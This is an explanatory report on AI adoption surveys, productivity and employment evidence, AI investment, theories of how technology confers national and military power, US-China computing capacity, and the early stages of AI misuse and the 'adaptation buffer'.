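Three American surveys in late 2025 produced different figures for AI adoption. Allen (2026) explains in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that each measured something different. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that 78 percent of the workforce was at firms that used AI.

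### Why the surveys disagree

Part of the gap comes from counting firms in one survey and people in another. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Less than 1 percent of firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56 percent of workers. These large firms are also more likely to use AI. By October 2026, 41 percent of them used it, against 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). At those rates, about 23 percent of firms use AI, and the firms that use it employ about 34 percent of workers.

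Allen thinks such differences in sampling and weighting are the biggest reason the surveys disagree. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, has since weighted the Bureau's answers by employment, which raises its rate for the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 percent. The executives' survey gave 78 percent for about the same time, so weighting closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap.

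The rest of the difference must come from the questions and who answers them. Firms that answered the Census Bureau's older, narrower question about producing goods and services may still report only substantial uses. About a tenth of the Bureau's respondents say they don't know. Executives may know more about their firms, or feel pressure to say they use AI.

The Census figures probably miss some use. They put 32 percent of the workforce at firms that use AI, but 41 percent of workers in the workers' survey said they use it. Some employees probably use chatbots that their employer doesn't know about or doesn't count.

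Two other widely quoted figures come from unusual samples. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that this covers only businesses whose transactions pass through the payments company Ramp. McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten comes from a worldwide survey in which 36 percent of respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

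| What it measures in the United States, unless stated | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Second quarter of 2026 | 45% |
| Workers who used it every day in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |
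| Workforce at firms that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Ramp's business customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| McKinsey respondents whose organisation uses AI regularly (worldwide) | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |

The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to how fast AI is spreading among firms, because it is large and runs every two weeks. On the survey's broader wording, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the adoption rate rising from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The ratio of users to non-users is doubling about every 16 or 17 months, compared with six and a half years for computers at work. If AI keeps spreading at its current pace, it would reach half of American firms around the start of 2029. The pace could change, and firms that have no use for AI may never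 adopt it.

The trend will be harder to follow from here. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Some firms may answer the new question differently even if their use hasn't changed.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees once a year. It found that 20 percent used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. The rate was 42 percent in Denmark and about 5 percent in Romania. The most comparable American figure, from the Census survey, is between 22 and 24 percent for firms with 10 to 49 employees, but it dates from almost a year later. The difference between Denmark and Romania is much larger than the difference between the EU and the United States.

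### How much people use it

Of the 41 percent of workers who used generative AI in November 2025, most used it weekly, but fewer than a third used it daily. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 35 percent of executives, the largest group, used AI for up to an hour a week. Firms tend to confine AI to a few departments. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Federal Reserve staff paper, lists computing, personnel, marketing, finance and strategy as common uses and reports that research and development, where AI could prompt further inventions, lags behind.

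The widest survey of what AI has done for firms is Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*. Working with the central banks of three of the countries and an Australian university, they put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that:

- 69 percent of firms used AI, and 75 percent expected to within three years.
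- More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, but the average was 1.5 hours a week.
- More than 90 percent reported no effect on their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on sales per employee.
- Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent.

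An executive who reports no effect from AI may have missed a small one. If AI saves a firm 1 percent of its staff's time, nobody there could detect the gain without a careful comparison, because prices, orders or staff turnover can easily move sales per employee by several percent in a year. Executives' answers therefore rule out large effects at most firms, but not small ones.

The forecast of 1.4 percent is modest, at just under half a percent a year. The total is still about twice what Acemoglu expects over a decade, though his figure is for total factor productivity and this one is for output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. American executives expected 2.25 percent. The jobs forecast amounts to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028, while American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

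We can judge such forecasts partly by how earlier ones turned out. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) that compares the share of firms that expected to use AI in six months with the share that did. In 2023 firms expected the share to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to use AI, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 percent did. Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. Predicting what it will do for them is much harder, and the reasons that early adopters gave for using it didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

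A second survey of executives is more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, report productivity gains at typical American firms, mostly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. The sample was 734 senior finance executives, according to a column on the study published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. The study also found that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. The executives may be seeing benefits that haven't reached the accounts yet, or overestimating them.

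### Trials of single tasks

Experiments on particular tasks find much larger effects than executives report. The main example in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) is a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents at one software company. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by about 14 percent on average, with much larger gains for novices and little gain for the most experienced agents. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. Support conversations are short and similar, though, so the result may not carry over to less standardised work.

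Frey compares this with an early 2025 trial by METR, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Those tasks took 19 percent longer, though the programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. That misjudgement is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

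The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a larger trial later in 2025, and in February 2026 it estimated that programmers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, though the margin of error still included the possibility of no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and stayed out of the trial or held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. Such randomised trials are getting harder to run as the tools improve.

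A gain on one task can shrink before it reaches a firm's output. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) give bottlenecks elsewhere in production as one reason. If writing code takes a programmer a fifth of the week and AI halves that time, the programmer saves a tenth of the week. Less of that saving reaches customers if the firm can't test and release code any faster, as Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub.

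The Danish economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied whether these experimental gains had affected people's pay. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

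This is strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots, because it uses official records of pay and hours and compares users with similar workers. We can infer little from it about the agents that came later, which carry out whole tasks instead of answering questions. Pay may also respond slowly, because collective agreements cover most Danish workers and an employee who gets more done may have to wait until the next round of bargaining for a raise.

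The Danish figure gives a rough idea of what to expect in national statistics. If 45 percent of workers use AI and each saves 3 percent of their time, the economy saves about 1.4 percent of its working hours. Over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.4 percentage points a year if people spend all the saved time producing something else, or 0.2 points if they spend half of it on longer breaks or on checking their work. Newer tools should save more, but as of late 2025 only 12 percent of workers used any of them daily.

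### Productivity in the national accounts

Official figures show American productivity growing faster. Output per hour rose 2.9 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), compared with a long-run average of about 2 percent. Ma (2026) reported in *Fortune* in February on the argument that a productivity take-off had begun. Its best-known advocate, Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, thinks the economy is moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it.

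Most economists who have examined the figures closely don't credit AI with much of the pickup in productivity growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. The pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread, so its start needs another explanation. AI could still be one reason growth has stayed high since 2025, when many more firms were using it.

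Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but a small set of industries accounted for most of the national increase, and adoption explained little of it. Soto and colleagues divided industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the differences between the groups have been fairly steady over time, which is weaker evidence of an AI effect than a widening gap would be.

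BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) estimated AI's effects on individual industries in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, they found that AI raised productivity and let industries use fewer inputs, but the finding was less robust when they set the model up differently.

Productivity figures also move with the business cycle. A restaurant with three cooks produces more meals per hour on a busy night than on a quiet one, although nobody has learned to cook faster. The San Francisco Fed publishes a series that tries to remove this effect by estimating how hard firms work their staff and machines. Frey reports that this series grew by only 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025, against a headline rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*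 starts from a headline figure of about 2.5 percent and finds that the boom disappears after a cyclical adjustment for either hours or how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

Frey's comparison exaggerates the difference. The San Francisco series measures total factor productivity, which leaves out growth that comes from giving workers more equipment, so it would usually be lower than growth in output per hour even if the business cycle had no effect. One of his numbers covers a year and the other a single quarter, at an annual rate. Estimates of how hard people are working are also uncertain. The adjusted series still makes a large technology-driven boom in 2025 unlikely, but the 0.2 percent estimate is too imprecise to show that AI had no effect.

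Building data centers can raise measured productivity before any customer uses the new computers. Construction and equipment count as output, and they need few workers per dollar spent. If firms invest another $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy and spend half of it on imports, output rises by 0.5 percent while hours worked hardly change. Output per hour then rises by almost 0.5 percent.

### Jobs

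Firms that use AI rarely say it has changed how many people they employ. In a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent of them said AI had increased their employment, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it and 95.7 percent saw no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers two years earlier were almost the same. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), based on surveys of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, supports the same conclusion.

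These surveys would miss some losses, because a firm that hires four graduates instead of six may not think of that as a cut or connect it with AI. The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers like these. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations and to older workers in the same jobs.

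A relative fall in employment can be larger than the absolute fall. If employment of the exposed young workers fell by 7.6 percent while employment of the comparison groups rose by 10 percent, the relative fall would be 16 percent. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also compared workers within the same firm, so trouble at particular companies doesn't explain the result. But cost-cutting unrelated to AI could still explain some of it, because firms that want to save money often stop hiring beginners first. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and software development is among the most exposed occupations.

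By contrast, Highfill and Samuels found in their main model that AI was associated with a shift towards younger and relatively less educated workers.

The fall for young workers is compatible with Esposito and Zhang's null result for whole industries. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of exposed jobs, and exposed jobs are a fifth of all employment (assumed figures), a 16 percent fall for that group removes 0.26 percent of all jobs. Ordinary differences between industries would hide a change of that size. Esposito and Zhang's model also suggests that any effect so far would be small. Hired hours would fall by 4.6 percent if firms adopted a given improvement in AI all at once, but by only about a quarter of a percent at the lowest point if it spread over seven years. They note that the data would look the same if AI had no effect. Other studies they cite find 10 to 20 percent more new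 businesses in industries where AI can help with the tasks of starting a firm.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US reported a larger loss, calculating that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

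The size of that gap depends on the trend. If the country had 60 million white-collar jobs and the old trend overstated normal growth by 0.4 percentage points a year, that error alone would produce a gap of about 1.5 million jobs after six years. The timing also doesn't fit AI very well, since the Census Bureau found only 3.7 percent of firms using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, five months after the decline began. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are more plausible causes of the initial decline. AI could be a larger part of the later decline. If so, the losses since 2025 should be concentrated in the white-collar occupations where AI is most useful, which a single total for all white-collar jobs can't show.

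### Where effects came early

AI's clearest economic effect so far is investment. As of October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned as much as $740 billion of capital spending for the year, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The Federal Reserve paper projects that data center spending will reach an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, over 2 percent of American output. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centers and related spending accounted for roughly 90 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025.

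That share overstates how much AI added to domestic production, because about half of the spending goes on imports, which count towards other countries' output. Soto and colleagues subtract imported computers and parts, and find that AI-related spending still contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that imports offset much of the contribution in some quarters. Without AI, some of the money would probably have gone into other investments, so the share is too high for that reason as well.

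Investment came early because it depends on what a few companies expect, rather than on millions of users changing how they work. Alphabet, for example, can build now for demand it expects in 2028. Physical supply now limits the pace of investment. Delivery times for some gas turbines, which power data centers, have risen from two years to more than five, according to 金融界.

That spending led directly to chip sales. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $81.6 billion in the spring of 2026, of which $75.2 billion came from data centers (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*). It reached $115.8 billion in the quarter the company reported in November. The companies that buy the chips recover their cost only if their own customers pay enough for AI.

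Those customers pay much less so far. *The Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. The figure depends on how sales are counted, and a widely quoted September estimate of $70 billion included sales through partners in full. The $50 billion is about a sixth of 1 percent of the $30 trillion US economy, and some of it comes from outside the United States. That is a large sum for a company whose main product is four years old, but it is still too small to show up in national productivity.

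Software developers were the first AI users to change their work. Appel and colleagues found that coding made up 36 percent of conversations on Anthropic's Claude app in 2025, more than any other type of work. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software handed over whole tasks in 77 percent of cases, compared with about half in the app. According to the Federal Reserve paper, AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

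Programming had few of the obstacles that delay AI elsewhere. Automatic tests do much of the checking, the files are already digital, and a programmer can start using a new tool without waiting for the company to redesign other jobs. A faulty change can often be undone before a customer sees it, which limits the harm from mistakes. In a law firm, by contrast, an expert often has to check the output by hand. Frey mentions a leading New York law firm that filed an emergency motion with invented citations in 2026. The firm's own review missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them.

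Prices also rose before the gains from using AI arrived. The Federal Reserve paper tracks a group of consumer goods that includes computers, video and audio equipment and software. Their prices had been falling by about 3 percent a year, but rose by almost 8 percent in the year to March 2026, partly because data centers were competing for memory chips and storage. A small firm that has never used AI may therefore already be paying more for laptops.

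## From capability to national and military advantage

Political scientists disagree about which kind of technical lead makes a country powerful, and the two main answers imply very different delays before it does so. In the older, leading-sector view, a country that dominates a new, fast-growing industry earns unusually high profits until its rivals catch up, and it can spend them on further inventions and on its armed forces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of this view, in which great powers reach the top through a near-monopoly on innovation in such industries. If this view is right, the gains come early, while the monopoly lasts.

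Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University rejects this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that gains most is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology through most of its industries, even if another country invented it. This requires what he calls skill infrastructure, or education that teaches large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply the technology. Mechanics' institutes provided it through evening lectures during Britain's industrial revolution, and universities later provided it for computers through computer science degrees. An economy takes decades to absorb such a technology, so in Ding's account power shifts decades after the invention.

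### American machine tools and German dyes

One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes and had some of the best chemists, so on the leading-sector view it should have pulled ahead. According to *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of the book with a reply by Ding, he attributes the American surge in productivity to the spread of machine tools such as lathes and milling machines.

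American gun makers had used these tools to cut metal parts so alike that any part would fit any gun of the same model. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and later cars needed the same accuracy, so toolmakers could sell to all of them and mechanics could use their skills across these industries. A better dye, by contrast, helped few firms outside textiles. The spread of electric motors also fits Ding's argument, since British and German factories were more than a decade behind American ones in using electricity.

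### Objections to both views

Drezner, one of the reviewers, objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can count the fields whose patents mention a technology. That would show how widely inventors are trying to use it, but not whether firms will profit. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a similar problem with skill infrastructure. They point out that Ding doesn't specify which institutions work, so researchers may be tempted to credit whatever schools the winner had, much as biologists credit a successful group's most striking trait.

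Drezner also says the book leaves out politics. Spreading a technology creates losers, who may resist, and few politicians will make sacrifices now for an advantage that arrives in 30 years. Ding accepts that the politics need more study. He suggests that governments neglect diffusion partly because its benefits are scattered across many groups, while a policy to dominate one industry has a few obvious winners.

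David Kang disputes Ding's use of Japan as evidence. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms put computers into more kinds of business, and Japan never overtook the United States. Kang thinks Japan was too small to do so. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the income per person.

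Ding answers that efficiency matters as well as size, and that Japan came close, with income per person peaking at around 85 percent of the American level and total output at 71 percent. Those two figures can't use the same prices, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 percent of its income per person would give only about 43 percent of its output. The 71 percent probably reflects the strong yen of the time. The choice of prices also affects the comparison with China. Ding puts China's output at about 65 percent of America's and concludes that it has further to go than Japan did. That holds at market exchange rates, but China's economy is already larger than America's after adjusting for China's lower prices.

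Germany's strength in chemicals and Japan's in electronics did not make either country the leading power, which is a problem for the leading-sector view. The view is more persuasive when the leader can withhold something its rivals need, and Washington's limits on sales of advanced chips to China follow that logic. Ding thinks American policymakers worry too much about leaks and too little about training, and he calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students who would add to America's AI engineers.

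### What a military innovation demands

Ding's theory concerns economic power, which pays for armies but doesn't determine how well they use new weapons. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. According to Horowitz's dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, states that lack either can instead counter the innovation, form alliances or move towards neutrality.

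The theory implies that an expensive weapon that fits existing forces can spread quickly among the few states that can pay for it, while a cheaper one that disrupts military careers and habits may take decades to matter, even in rich countries. Horowitz tests the theory on aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism.

Organisational capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz used age as the measure for terrorist groups, assuming that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argue that size is a better measure. Without an agreed measure, it's easy to conclude that any army that failed to adapt must have been inflexible.

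### Tanks and the atomic bomb

Britain first used tanks in battle in September 1916, only about 19 months after setting up a committee to develop them. They moved at walking pace and often broke down, so part of the delay that followed was spent waiting for better machines. By May 1940, the quality of the machines was no longer the main limit. France had about 3,000 tanks to Germany's 2,400, and many of the French ones had thicker armour and bigger guns.

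Germany had put its tanks into ten armoured divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers, and nearly all of the tanks had radios. France had assigned most of its tanks to support infantry along the front. The German divisions reached the English Channel ten days after the attack began. Their route helped, because the best French mobile forces had gone into Belgium and the Netherlands while the main attack came through the Ardennes forest further south. But hardware didn't decide the campaign. The peace treaty of 1919 had banned Germany from having tanks, and Germany formed its first armoured divisions only in 1935. Nearly 24 years passed between the first tanks and a decisive use of them.

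The atomic bomb took less than seven years. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and used two in August. Little happened for much of that time. The first American grant for the work was $6,000, and the army took over only in 1942. The government then spent about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of its spending on the war, and employed around 125,000 people at the peak. It paid for several ways of making the explosive material at once, so that the failure of one wouldn't hold up the others.

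Spending more money could speed up development because the bomb required a new industry but hardly any change in the armed forces. The unit that dropped it had about 1,800 people and flew modified versions of an existing bomber. Tanks required thousands of officers to learn a different way of fighting, and many cavalry and infantry officers stood to lose from the change. The Second World War also created an urgency that armies in the 1920s didn't have, so Horowitz's two factors aren't the only differences between the cases. Still, countries had also built the first tanks quickly during the First World War, and armies then spent two decades arguing about how to use them.

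Germany discovered fission but never built a bomb. The United States built the first one but lost its monopoly in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb developed with help from spies. Even during that monopoly, the United States couldn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, so a country can be the only one with a working weapon and still not get what it wants.

### Armies adopting AI in 2026

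The tank is probably the closer comparison for much of what armies want from AI, such as analysing intelligence and planning operations. A model is cheap to run and easy to copy, but using it well changes who sees which data and who makes decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano regard the plan to put commercial language models on American military networks as a change in decision-making authority.

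Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the name the US Defense Department now uses), also treats organisation as the obstacle. His AI strategy, issued in January (Department of War, 2026), describes adoption rates as "decisive variables in the AI era" (quoted in GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). It sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in law. It also includes seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and a 30-day rule for model parity, which aims to get new commercial models to the military within a month of their release (Courtney, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*).

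Some of these barriers exist for good reason. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth treats obstacles in data sharing, contracting, and testing and evaluation as "operational risks" to remove. Testing takes time, but without it commanders are more likely to discover a model's mistakes in combat.

The department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.5 million daily users in June, six months after its launch (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The department has about 3 million personnel, so the ratio of users to non-users doubled roughly every five weeks, compared with every 16 or 17 months for American firms. In September the platform had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The number of "power users"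 better reflects how intensively people use the platform, and it is about half a million, or one in six of the department's personnel (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

The department could offer GenAI.mil to everybody at once, but writing memos faster doesn't win battles. The Maven Smart System is closer to combat: it combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors and helps commanders choose targets. It grew out of a project that began in 2017, and by September 2026 more than 100,000 personnel used it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Units that give up their old systems have to change how they work, so these replacements are better evidence of reorganisation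 than the number of accounts.

China's official documents set out similar aims. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and in 2020 the Communist Party's leaders called for the armed forces to speed up the use of AI alongside other modernisation by 2027. But the Chinese military doesn't publish user numbers like the Pentagon's, so we can compare the two countries' intentions but not their adoption. American adoption may also become harder to track. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that after the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November 2026 on President Trump's orders, experts urged it to publish the kind of information the office used to supply.

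### Computing power

The gap in computing power is easier to measure, because data centers are visible from space. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and estimated how much heat it could remove, and from that how much power the computers could use. They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site's capacity is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

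The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. If we treat the estimate for Colossus 2 as exact, Horinger has between 3 and 12 percent of its capacity. Horinger is also growing slowly. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building was running by June 2025, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

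China can supply the electricity for AI, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes a power build-out that could help narrow the gap. Getting enough chips is harder. Huawei's 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's recent chips have about 2.5 times. Matching one of them takes more than three 910Cs, and Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

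Estimates of the US lead over China in computing power vary widely. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio of total US to Chinese capacity at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at seven to one. The ratio between the two companies is probably higher because Nvidia sells to the whole world, while China also uses imported chips and those of other Chinese makers.

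Wang estimates that American models have a lead of only six to nine months over Chinese models, so the American advantage in computing power, which determines how many copies of a model a country can run, may last longer. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models were just as good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces as China. That would be an advantage only if firms and military units had suitable work for them. The lead in models is also easier to lose, because a rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could run it as soon as it had the computers.

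### Chinese models in American firms

Some American firms already run Chinese models legally. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (*The Record*, 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They call the trend a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

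On the leading-sector view, this would be a Chinese success, since Chinese developers are winning users in their rival's home market, although they earn little from copies that run on other people's machines. In Ding's theory, the United States could benefit most, because its firms get a cheap general-purpose technology to spread through the economy. Wei and Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign technology might create bottlenecks. A downloaded model would keep working if relations broke down, but its users would lose access to the next version. The House chairs warn that removing the models would take years.

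Unlike steam engines or tanks, AI models increasingly do the research that improves them. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast. A small lead could then keep growing and become decisive before either country's firms or armed forces learn to use the models they already have.

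## From capability to harm, and the time left to defenders

An attacker can put a new AI capability to use with less preparation than an army or a firm needs. Before a company hands work to an AI agent, it wants the agent to be right nearly every time, connected to its records and approved by a lawyer. An attacker can do without all three. No employer would keep an agent that failed 199 times in 200, but if an automated attack fails that often, someone who tries it on 10,000 servers still gets into about 50.

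This advantage depends on attackers losing little when they fail. Trying another server takes almost no money or effort, whereas each failure takes money and time from someone planning physical violence and makes their arrest more likely. New capabilities should therefore raise the risk of computer crime sooner than the risk of attacks with weapons.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. A developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write fraudulent emails tailored to particular employees of a company. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files, and the impact might be that a foreign state buys weapon designs stolen from those files.

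Because the danger rises at the second step, governments may have to act before any harm has occurred. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises basing security measures on what AI systems can do, while measures for workers can wait for observed effects such as job losses. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait.

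### Who can train a dangerous model

How soon attackers get a capability depends partly on what it costs to reproduce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls as chips get cheaper and better algorithms need less computing. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

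Let *f*ₜ(*i*) be the best performance a developer can get by spending *i* dollars on training in year *t*. As training becomes more efficient, *f* rises for every *i*. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance, so the developers who spend the most can build more capable models.

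In this example, three developers have fixed budgets. Capability X costs $1 billion to train in year 0, and the cost falls tenfold every two years, the rate claimed for GPT-3.

| Training budget | Reaches capability X in | What its year 4 model would have cost in year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | year 0 | $100 billion |
| $10 million | year 4 | $1 billion |
| $100,000 | year 8 | $10 million |

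By the time the middle developer reaches X, the leader has a far better model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first and may be able to use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models do. Leaders have also raised their budgets faster than others, which widens their lead.

The leading developer's advantage can disappear. Once a task is nearly solved, as reading handwritten digits was by the early 2000s, further spending gains little and smaller developers catch up. In some fields a better model may not help the defender much; for example, a strong biology model might not find a cure for something a weaker one helped to make. Some dangerous abilities may appear first in small, specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the computing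 that GPT-3 did.

The example also assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can use the model without the wait shown in the table, and the developer can't take the weights back.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments can't keep a fixed level of capability out of reach for long. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb still takes a lot of enriched uranium. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to monitor anyone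 with a large plot of land.

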